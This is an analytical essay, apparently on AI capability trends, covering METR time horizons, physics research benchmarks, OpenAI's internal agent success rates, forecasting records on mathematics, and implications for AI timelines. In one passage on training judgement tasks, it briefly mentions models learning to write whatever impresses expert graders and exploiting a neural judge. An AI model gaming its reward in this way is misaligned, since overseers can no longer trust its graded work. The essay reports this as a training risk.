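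The November 2026 suite extends the range to longer tasks, but task length may not measure the same thing across that range. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Marcus and Davis objected in 2025 to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicted success well across METR's tasks as a whole, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason to assume that the same relationship holds for tasks longer than the suite contained. If difficulty levels off again above 30 hours, a model could go from week-long tasks to month-long tasks with only a small improvement.

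Kwa raises a related problem for very long tasks. People usually do months-long projects with colleagues and a manager, whereas METR's earlier tasks involved no such contact. A three-year time horizon could mean that AI can work for three years with normal feedback from a manager, or with none, and results on the earlier tasks don't show which.

### Steady doubling or steady steps

Greenblatt's February 2025 calculation started from a time horizon of one hour for software. By September 2026, 19 months later, his cautious doubling time of six months would have given 9 hours, and the four months he considered reasonable would have given 27. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Using the older suite makes little difference. From the same one-hour start, even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours after one year,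 implies a doubling time of just over five months.

METR's own extrapolation was also too slow. In 2025 it predicted that AI would reach a task length of 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, which would take seven months at the recent rate and 14 months at the original rate, so AI would reach that length in 2027 either way.

Harth had expected a steady gain in reliable steps instead. METR's tasks are easy to check, which favours fast progress. He also thought human time would grow faster than the number of steps, so a steady gain in steps could look like accelerating growth in hours.

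To allow for this, we can suppose that human time grows with the square of the number of steps, so twice as many steps take a person four times as long. Steady progress in steps would raise the square root of the time horizon by the same amount each month. With the horizon in minutes, its square root was about 2 for GPT-4 and 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23 months later. It reached 18 for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after that, and 49 for GPT-6 Astra after another ten. The gain per month rose from 0.3 to 1.1 and then to 3.1.

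The last of these gains is the least certain, because it depends on the new suite. The rate would only match that of 2025 if GPT-6 Astra's time horizon were about 14 hours instead of 40. An error that large is possible, given how wide the interval for Opus 4.6 is. But the rate had already risen about fourfold before then, on tasks that METR had measured better. Steady doubling therefore fits the record much better than growth in equal steps, and the main surprise has been how short the doubling time became.

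## Tasks that current systems still do poorly

In a test published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed fewer than a quarter of its attempts at whole research projects in physics. A month earlier, physicists had reported that the same model solved 49 of 50 research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. An expert had chosen and precisely stated the problem for each calculation, while the projects required the model to work out for itself what to calculate and whether to believe the result.

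### Single calculations and whole projects

The 50 calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came from specialists. The answers had to be unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it until the old answer no longer applied. One problem is to calculate when the entropy of the radiation from a stretched-out kind of black hole stops rising, a moment called the Page time. To solve it, a physicist has to find a paper on the same question in five dimensions, rewrite the equations for four, write a program that solves them without failing at the end points, and extract the time from the solution. Each step depends on the one before. One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

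GPT-6 Astra got no hints, but it could search the web and run programs. It cost $2.33 per problem on average. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but in each case the experts then found a subtle error in their own solution, and the model's answer was right. Without web search, it still solved 46 problems.

The one problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The author knew which equation the curve had come from, and the intended answer depends on a loose reading of the question, so this failure is poor evidence that reasoning broke down over many steps. A weaker Chinese model, GLM 5.3, did break down in that way when it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

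A concrete calculation comes late in physics research, so Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that AI can do the research alone. Someone must first construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and the new problems they suggest focus on details that a physicist might find dull. The team acknowledges that it hasn't measured either weakness.

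*FrontierPhysics* (Bingran You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did test the earlier stages. For this benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. In each task, the model gets a short brief, like one a professor might give at the start of a project. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, make a plan, do the work and write a paper. A program checks the numerical results. An AI reviewer then marks the paper and the record of the work against the physicist's criteria, some of which are compulsory.

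Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (three at each task). GPT-6 Astra passed 39. Attempts with correct numbers often failed a compulsory criterion. This happened in 31 of the 77 attempts where Opus 5.5 got the numbers right, and in 39 of 53 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These tasks may be hard partly because they are long. The physicists reported more than 8,000 hours of work on the original projects, or over 140 hours per task, whereas GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours. If its odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles, as they did for the invented agent in the previous section, it should pass about 22% of attempts at tasks this long. It passed 23%. The match is partly luck, because the halving is an assumption and the physicists didn't record their hours the way METR does.

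All 39 of GPT-6 Astra's passes on these long projects came from 17 tasks. It passed about three-quarters of its attempts at those tasks and failed every attempt at the other 39 tasks. If every attempt had the same 23% chance of success, it would have passed at least once on about 31 tasks. Small random slips should make success vary more from one attempt to the next. The tasks surely differ in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that the model lacked something specific on the tasks it failed.

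To find the causes, the physicists read the records of another 168 attempts, which GPT-6 Astra had made at a slightly lower effort setting. The graders had failed 143 of these, nine of them wrongly. The physicists assigned each failure one or more causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough | 48% |
| Poor physical intuition | 34% |
| Poor use of earlier research | 27% |
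| Not following the instructions | 26% |

A typical lapse of rigour was a circular check, in which the model tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. For example, a model might assume that a source of noise is negligible, leave it out of a simulation, and test its analysis on the simulated data. The analysis would pass however large the real noise was. Wrong calculations and gaps in physics knowledge were not among the main causes of failure.

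A wrong assumption is a failure of serial reasoning in the sense that every later step depends on it. But making each step more accurate wouldn't help, since every later step may follow correctly from the one before. In mathematics, Lean rejects invalid steps and the axioms are agreed in advance, but no program can check an assumption about a laboratory in this way.

Failures of intuition depend even less on the length of the reasoning. In some attempts, the model understood every source of error in an experiment but couldn't tell which one mattered most. In others, it kept adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a fault, so more steps would only have led to more adjustments. The categories are somewhat subjective, though, because the people who assigned them had also set the tasks, and a researcher can easily see a lack of intuition in any approach that differs from their own.

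### Judging ideas and arguments

Deciding what to work on is a judgement task, so experts have to assess the result. Kinniment and colleagues at METR published tests in November 2026 that included two judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

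The philosophical task is better evidence about serial reasoning. A model that can help write a 76,000-line proof should have no trouble following a philosophical argument from start to finish. To score the argument well, it also has to notice when a premise is implausible or when the author has ignored a serious objection. Designing an evaluation takes longer, so length could be part of the problem in that task. The evaluation-design result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by METR's own researchers would have passed the same test.

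Reasoning models can write out a long analysis of an argument, covering each premise, how it could be false and what would follow. The models in METR's test still scored the arguments worse than people did. This is some evidence against the view that judging an argument is serial reasoning, and that experts only seem to judge quickly because they have worked through many similar cases before.

Training is a better explanation, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where nobody can define success exactly or the outcome takes years to become clear, as it often does when researchers choose a new direction. A company could instead reward a model for agreeing with experts, but the reward would often be wrong, because experts disagree even about olympiad proofs and would probably disagree more about research ideas. The model might also learn to write whatever impresses the experts,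 just as DeepSeek found that models learn to exploit a neural judge.

### Inventing a better method

Current systems can still do poorly on tasks whose results are quick to check. METR compared the cost of using agents and people to improve a method whose results are easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains its measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice on a smaller budget, and the humans are better on a larger one. The amount includes the researchers' time, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

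METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of more than 4% per step. METR interviewed two leading contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speedup. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

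Six models tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project and praised one by GPT-5.5, but many of the ideas were not very original.

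The agents had a hard starting point because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. Models released since, including GPT-6 Astra, might do better. But the results fit a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents are quick and cheap at simple tasks but fall behind people as the budget grows.

Anyone can check a speedrun result fairly quickly by timing a training run, but this check is worse than Lean because a run costs money and small gains are hard to tell from noise. These limits may partly explain why models do poorly on the speedrun. Finding an improvement is also partly serial, because each experiment should guide the next. But the contributors' account suggests that the main difficulty is thinking of changes worth testing, which is close to what Harth called type C reasoning.

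#### Who had the ideas at OpenAI

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on pretraining (the first stage of a model's training) credited people with every idea they considered central. They said the company's models had only helped to implement those ideas.

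The pretraining researchers gave a different account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 18. They said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

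These are a few people's recollections, and those people may prefer to think that the ideas were theirs. Even so, the change in pretraining took only about two months. One researcher claimed to have a better sense of which ideas deserve attention but had no confidence that this would last.

Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must review closely. Yet in a survey, 27 of 28 respondents said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who had the help of a 2024 model. Researchers can find a tool very useful even if it doesn't supply the main ideas.

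### Everyday work inside AI companies

Most research consists of smaller jobs such as starting training runs, fixing software and answering colleagues' questions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

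OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Correcting an agent partway through prevents an early mistake from ruining the rest of the task, so these successes aren't evidence that the agent could have finished alone.

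The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough test of whether length is the problem. Under the half-life formula that Ord first proposed, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on tasks twice as long, but the agents succeeded on 35%. Length also seems to matter less than it used to. Doubling it halved the odds of success in March, but by October reduced them by only a little over a third.

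The kind of work makes a much larger difference. The table combines OpenAI's own breakdown with two further figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
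| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent's odds of success are about 11 times higher on monitoring than on inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At October's rate, a task would have to become nearly 40 times as long to lower the odds that much. Differences in task length may still account for some of the gap, since monitoring tasks are probably shorter on average than programming tasks.

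Monitoring a run mostly involves many separate checks, few of which depend on an earlier result, so it requires little serial depth. Serving code probably requires more, but engineers can run it and measure its speed, so a lack of quick checks doesn't obviously explain the low score. The agents may have more trouble with what the tests don't cover, such as how a change will affect the rest of a large system.

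Success rates vary similarly across broader categories of task. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The agents still struggle to plan experiments. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced, so researchers were mostly doing this work themselves.

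### Why benchmarks give much longer task lengths

An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of roughly two hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At that rate, agents could complete tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in their favour, and about nine minutes at Google, which published its data when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

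Naam compared the companies' data with a prediction of how the models would do on METR's tasks. He based the prediction on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. Extrapolating from this gives task lengths of about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's. Any error in the prediction changes these ratios.

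The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and specialists who know the field can be up to ten times faster. A job that OpenAI counts as 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers as long as 160 minutes. That would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3, which is consistent with Naam's view that the difference in measurement can't explain the whole gap.

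Researchers also write vague requests, whereas METR's instructions can run to thousands of words. Some requests are impossible, and tools sometimes fail through no fault of the agent. Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's figure is meant to allow for such cases. It is debatable how far vague instructions excuse an agent, because an experienced colleague would often guess what the researcher wanted, or ask. FrontierPhysics also suggests that human experts would often have understood instructions that the model missed.

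Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what they delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate rises even if the model hasn't improved. But if they give a better model harder work, the rate understates the improvement.

This is a particular problem for Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. He found that OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend. OpenAI's published averages give different answers at 50% and 80%. Fitting METR's formula to the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives these rough estimates:

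| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% figure doubled about every five months, not far from METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, while the 80% figure hardly moved. They differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and left a larger share of the remaining failures on short tasks. The 80% estimates are especially crude, because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

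A 16-minute task leaves little room for a long chain of dependent steps. If agents still fail at one in five such tasks, they probably misunderstand the request, don't know enough about the company's systems or judge poorly. The flattening could also come from harder requests, since a short job can be difficult. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

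## How well forecasters predicted progress in mathematics

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have given dates that were too late, some by decades. These forecasts are easier to score than most because they usually name a date and a result that anyone can look up. But AI can improve faster on tests than in everyday work, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

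### Competition problems

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered cash prizes for predicting AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score by June 2022 was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva model.

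The prizes were small, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from a group with a good track record. That group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, even for 2026.

Some forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the June 2023 result, 69.6%, fell near the middle of the range he had published. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

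Forecasts for the IMO were further off. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a question on which their views of AI progress clearly differed. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) also calculated how much the result should change the weight given to each man's opinion. Yudkowsky had thought gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so a gold medal would double the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. Without one, the relative weight of Christiano's opinion would rise by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, because both men expected that outcome. A commenter objected that a doubling was far too much for two rough guesses, and Christiano largely agreed. When AI reached gold-medal level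 in July 2025, Yudkowsky's estimate proved closer, but he hadn't predicted it either. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and neither of the 2025 gold-medal systems solved that year's hardest problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in a 2022 tournament. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and the others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching olympiad gold by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the scores that models reached on MATH, and the AI specialists gave 21.4%.

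### Research mathematics

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet against AI producing first-rate research by itself. His opponent was Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) states that Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt offered odds of 3:1 and is the judge.

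Litt changed his mind within a year. He told Scientific American that the First Proof results in February 2026 were better than he had expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). In a statement that month, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). The bet is still open. The Riemann proof doesn't settle it, because Alpöge guided the work and nobody outside Anthropic knows what it cost.

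The Millennium Prize problems attracted many more forecasts. AI researchers answered a survey question about them in 2023 and again in December 2024. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* summarises the 2023 survey, and Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the later result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asked its experts when AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Traders bet on the date in two small Manifold markets, both titled *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*.

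| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | Millennium-type problem solved in 27 years (about 2050) | September 2026 |
| October 2024 | 17 Metaculus users | Median of December 2035 | Conditions not yet met |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| 2025 | Traders in two markets | 55% and 31% by the end of 2029 | September 2026 |
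| 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | November 2026 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann hypothesis perhaps proved by people and AI by 2050 | November 2026 |

The last two forecasts are the most striking, because they came after OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Understanding AI reports the superforecasters' 10%, and Hindustan Times reports Tao's date. Neither forecast is as bad as it looks, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, and Tao was suggesting a date by which a proof might be possible, not a median.

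The wording of a question can also add years to a forecast. Peer review alone could delay a "yes" on Metaculus until long after a proof appears. But no such condition explains why the typical date in surveys of AI researchers was about four years later in 2024 than in 2023, even though the models had improved.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked forecasts against what had happened by October 2026. He began with the figures in his own March 2025 article on whether human-level AI would arrive by 2030. About three were on track, and three or four were too slow. He then scored the formal forecasts he had made as a member of LEAP from August 2025, and compared them with those of the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The main results were:

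| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
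| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics and programming progressed much faster than Todd had forecast, and both results fell outside his ranges, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The results for his other three forecasts fell within his ranges. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Things they said were six months away typically took six to 18 months.

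Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and his verdict on company leaders is a rough impression. But the error on FrontierMath is too large to depend on such choices. He expected models to score 97% in 2030, and they nearly reached that score more than three years early.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects another two points every year will predict 12% four years later. But if the odds of solving a problem keep doubling each year, as they roughly did in that first year, the score will be about 40% by then. When the odds grow at a steady rate, scores therefore rise slowly for a long time and then very fast.

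This can't explain the whole error, because by the end of 2025 models had already passed Todd's FrontierMath figure for the end of 2026. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more accurate set of forecasts, from a survey in which 421 people predicted FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most had worked in AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Many could also use OpenAI's very recent announcement that o3 had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%.

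Other forecasters relied on a theory about what AI lacked. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In a July 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Litt listed likely obstacles to AI doing good mathematical research by itself, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Harth's claim that language models can't assess their own thoughts is a similar theory.

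Such theories can identify a real weakness without indicating how long it will last. Litt warned at the time that some of the obstacles might soon disappear or already be gone. Two of them were also less serious in mathematics than in most research, because Lean gives a clear reward for a correct proof and DeepMind had already generated plenty of practice problems for AlphaProof. Someone who reasoned from the difficulty of research in general would therefore have overestimated how long mathematics would take.

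Fast training on checkable problems is the best explanation for the size of the errors, because the same forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every area. Steinhardt's forecasters slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

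The many errors about mathematics also had shared causes, so they represent fewer separate failures than they seem to. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four AI results to which superforecasters had given probabilities of only 2.3% to 20.1%. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about one in 30,000. But better language models made all four more likely, so anyone who didn't foresee that improvement would be wrong about all of them. Most forecasts from 2024 and 2025 also shared a cause of error. They were too low largely because reinforcement learning worked so well.

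### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, because computers would read scans better than any human. The number of radiologists is now likely to grow by about 26% over the coming decades, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hinton now says he was wrong partly because hospitals did more scans when reading them became cheaper. He also says he based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't like people and spent all his time interpreting scans, while most radiologists do many other things too.

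The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%, and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated AI companies' earnings, though, predicting that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

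Forecasts of how quickly task length will grow look much too fast if they refer to real jobs, because OpenAI's records show that its agents reliably complete only far shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. A scenario in which AI takes over research depends more on performance in real jobs than on benchmarks.

People also tend to remember famous successes. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom's website had missed. Low forecasts that proved right are just as easy to forget. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will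 an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*).

A forecast about "any Millennium problem" comes true as soon as AI solves whichever one suits it best. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, TheZvi argues that this selection can't explain the Riemann proof, because people had named that problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This is a good answer to the concern about which problem was solved.

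Selection also affects which forecasters people remember. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but when enough people make forecasts, someone is nearly always right. The two Manifold markets gave very different figures for the same question, so the better-looking one, 55%, may be partly luck.

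### From mathematics to AI in general

Someone who predicted the FrontierMath scores well probably follows new results closely and revises their views quickly. Those habits should help with next year's benchmarks, but they don't seem to have much bearing on longer-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

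People can agree about future test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil had very different timelines, partly because Erdil considered benchmarks a poorer guide to progress towards human-level AI than Lifland did. Predicting the scores correctly therefore can't show which of them is right.

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor correctly expected gold by then, but also thought that little of fundamental importance would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics. The tasks that GPT-6 Astra still fails count against the second view. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes predictions that AI will improve quickly from predictions that it will transform the world. He thinks the first kind has clearly come true and finds the lack of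 disruption puzzling. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026, though many of them badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

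## What progress on proofs implies for AI timelines

The argument that progress on proofs should shorten AI timelines has four premises:

1. Long serial reasoning was one of the main obstacles to human-level AI.
2. Hard proofs measure how well a model can do it.
3. Models now produce hard proofs.
4. The ability carries over to the work that decides timelines, above all AI research.

If all four hold, models have overcome an obstacle that Harth expected to last more than a decade. Most of the disagreement is about whether the ability carries over to areas outside mathematics, because evidence from mathematics alone can't settle that.

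### Whether proofs removed a main obstacle

A system that can't reason coherently for more than a few steps can't run a research project, however good its ideas are. This is the best reason to count serial reasoning among the main obstacles, and AI progress since 2024 fits that view. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around when reasoning models appeared. It couldn't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effects of heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, which came in the same few months.

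Human-level AI may require several breakthroughs, in which case it will arrive only after the last of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose it needs both serial reasoning and a reliable long-term memory, and a forecaster expects serial reasoning in 2036 and memory in 2034. If serial reasoning arrives ten years early, the forecast for human-level AI moves by only two years, to 2034. In its early 2025 essay, Epoch AI listed long-term memory among the breakthroughs that AI still needed before it could automate all valuable work. The others were autonomy, robotics and the ability to handle several kinds of input, such as images and sound.

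Proofs are a strict test of serial reasoning because every step has to be right. But formal proofs in Lean mainly show how far a model can get when a checker catches its mistakes, and researchers in other fields rarely have such a checker. Claude Opus 5 wrote its olympiad proofs without tools, so it had no checker to rely on, but those proofs are short compared with research.

After 2026, few people dispute that models produce hard proofs, but people can still disagree about how much help the models need. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a system that needs an expert to steer it makes the expert faster without replacing them. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is stronger evidence that models can work independently, though mathematicians had already worked out simpler versions.

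### Carrying the ability over to AI research

Progress on proofs could lead to progress on other work in two ways. A model that learns to prove theorems might also get better at other work, because breaking up a problem, checking a result and abandoning a dead end are useful in any field. Or developers might apply the training method that worked for mathematics to other work. This would be slower, because they would need practice tasks and a way to grade them for each kind of work.

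Much of AI research seems suited to both. In a May 2026 essay summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark describes most of the field as "meat and potatoes" engineering: making systems larger, fixing faults and adjusting settings. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times by April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. AI systems also reached 95.5% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of research papers.

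These are mostly tasks with a number to improve or a known result to match, so they extend the argument from mathematics only a little. Clark accepts that AI systems have not yet produced an idea as important as the transformer. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well models can further train other models, the best systems scored about half as high as people.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This is a reason not to assume that abilities spread freely from one kind of task to another. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions like these. If so, reasoning models improved fastest where they had practised, even among tasks close to AI research. One benchmark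 is weak evidence, though, and the other three measures did accelerate.

Epoch AI's essay argued that reasoning models should do well where the model's original training text contains plenty of relevant information and a program or another model can easily check solutions. Mathematics meets both conditions. Epoch AI thought some work without formal proofs might meet them too, and gave the example of Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation*, a 1975 philosophy paper that most readers recognise as a strong argument. It also considered large improvements in legal writing, theoretical science and financial modelling plausible. METR's November 2026 result, in which models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, counts against this broader forecast, because developers can't use models to grade arguments if the models can't reliably recognise good ones.

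AI research also has checks, but many take a lot of time or compute. If a proof checker returns a result every minute and a large experiment takes a week, a model gets about 10,000 results on proofs for each experimental result. Small experiments are quicker, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A company could compensate for poor judgement by having agents test many more ideas, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents. That works well when failed attempts use little time and compute, but when every attempt needs a training run, someone still has to choose which ideas to test.

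People can make that choice for now, so AI that is good at checkable work could speed up AI research, and shorten timelines, before it has good judgement of its own. Evidence on whether this is already happening would have to come from companies rather than benchmarks.

### METR's study of Anthropic

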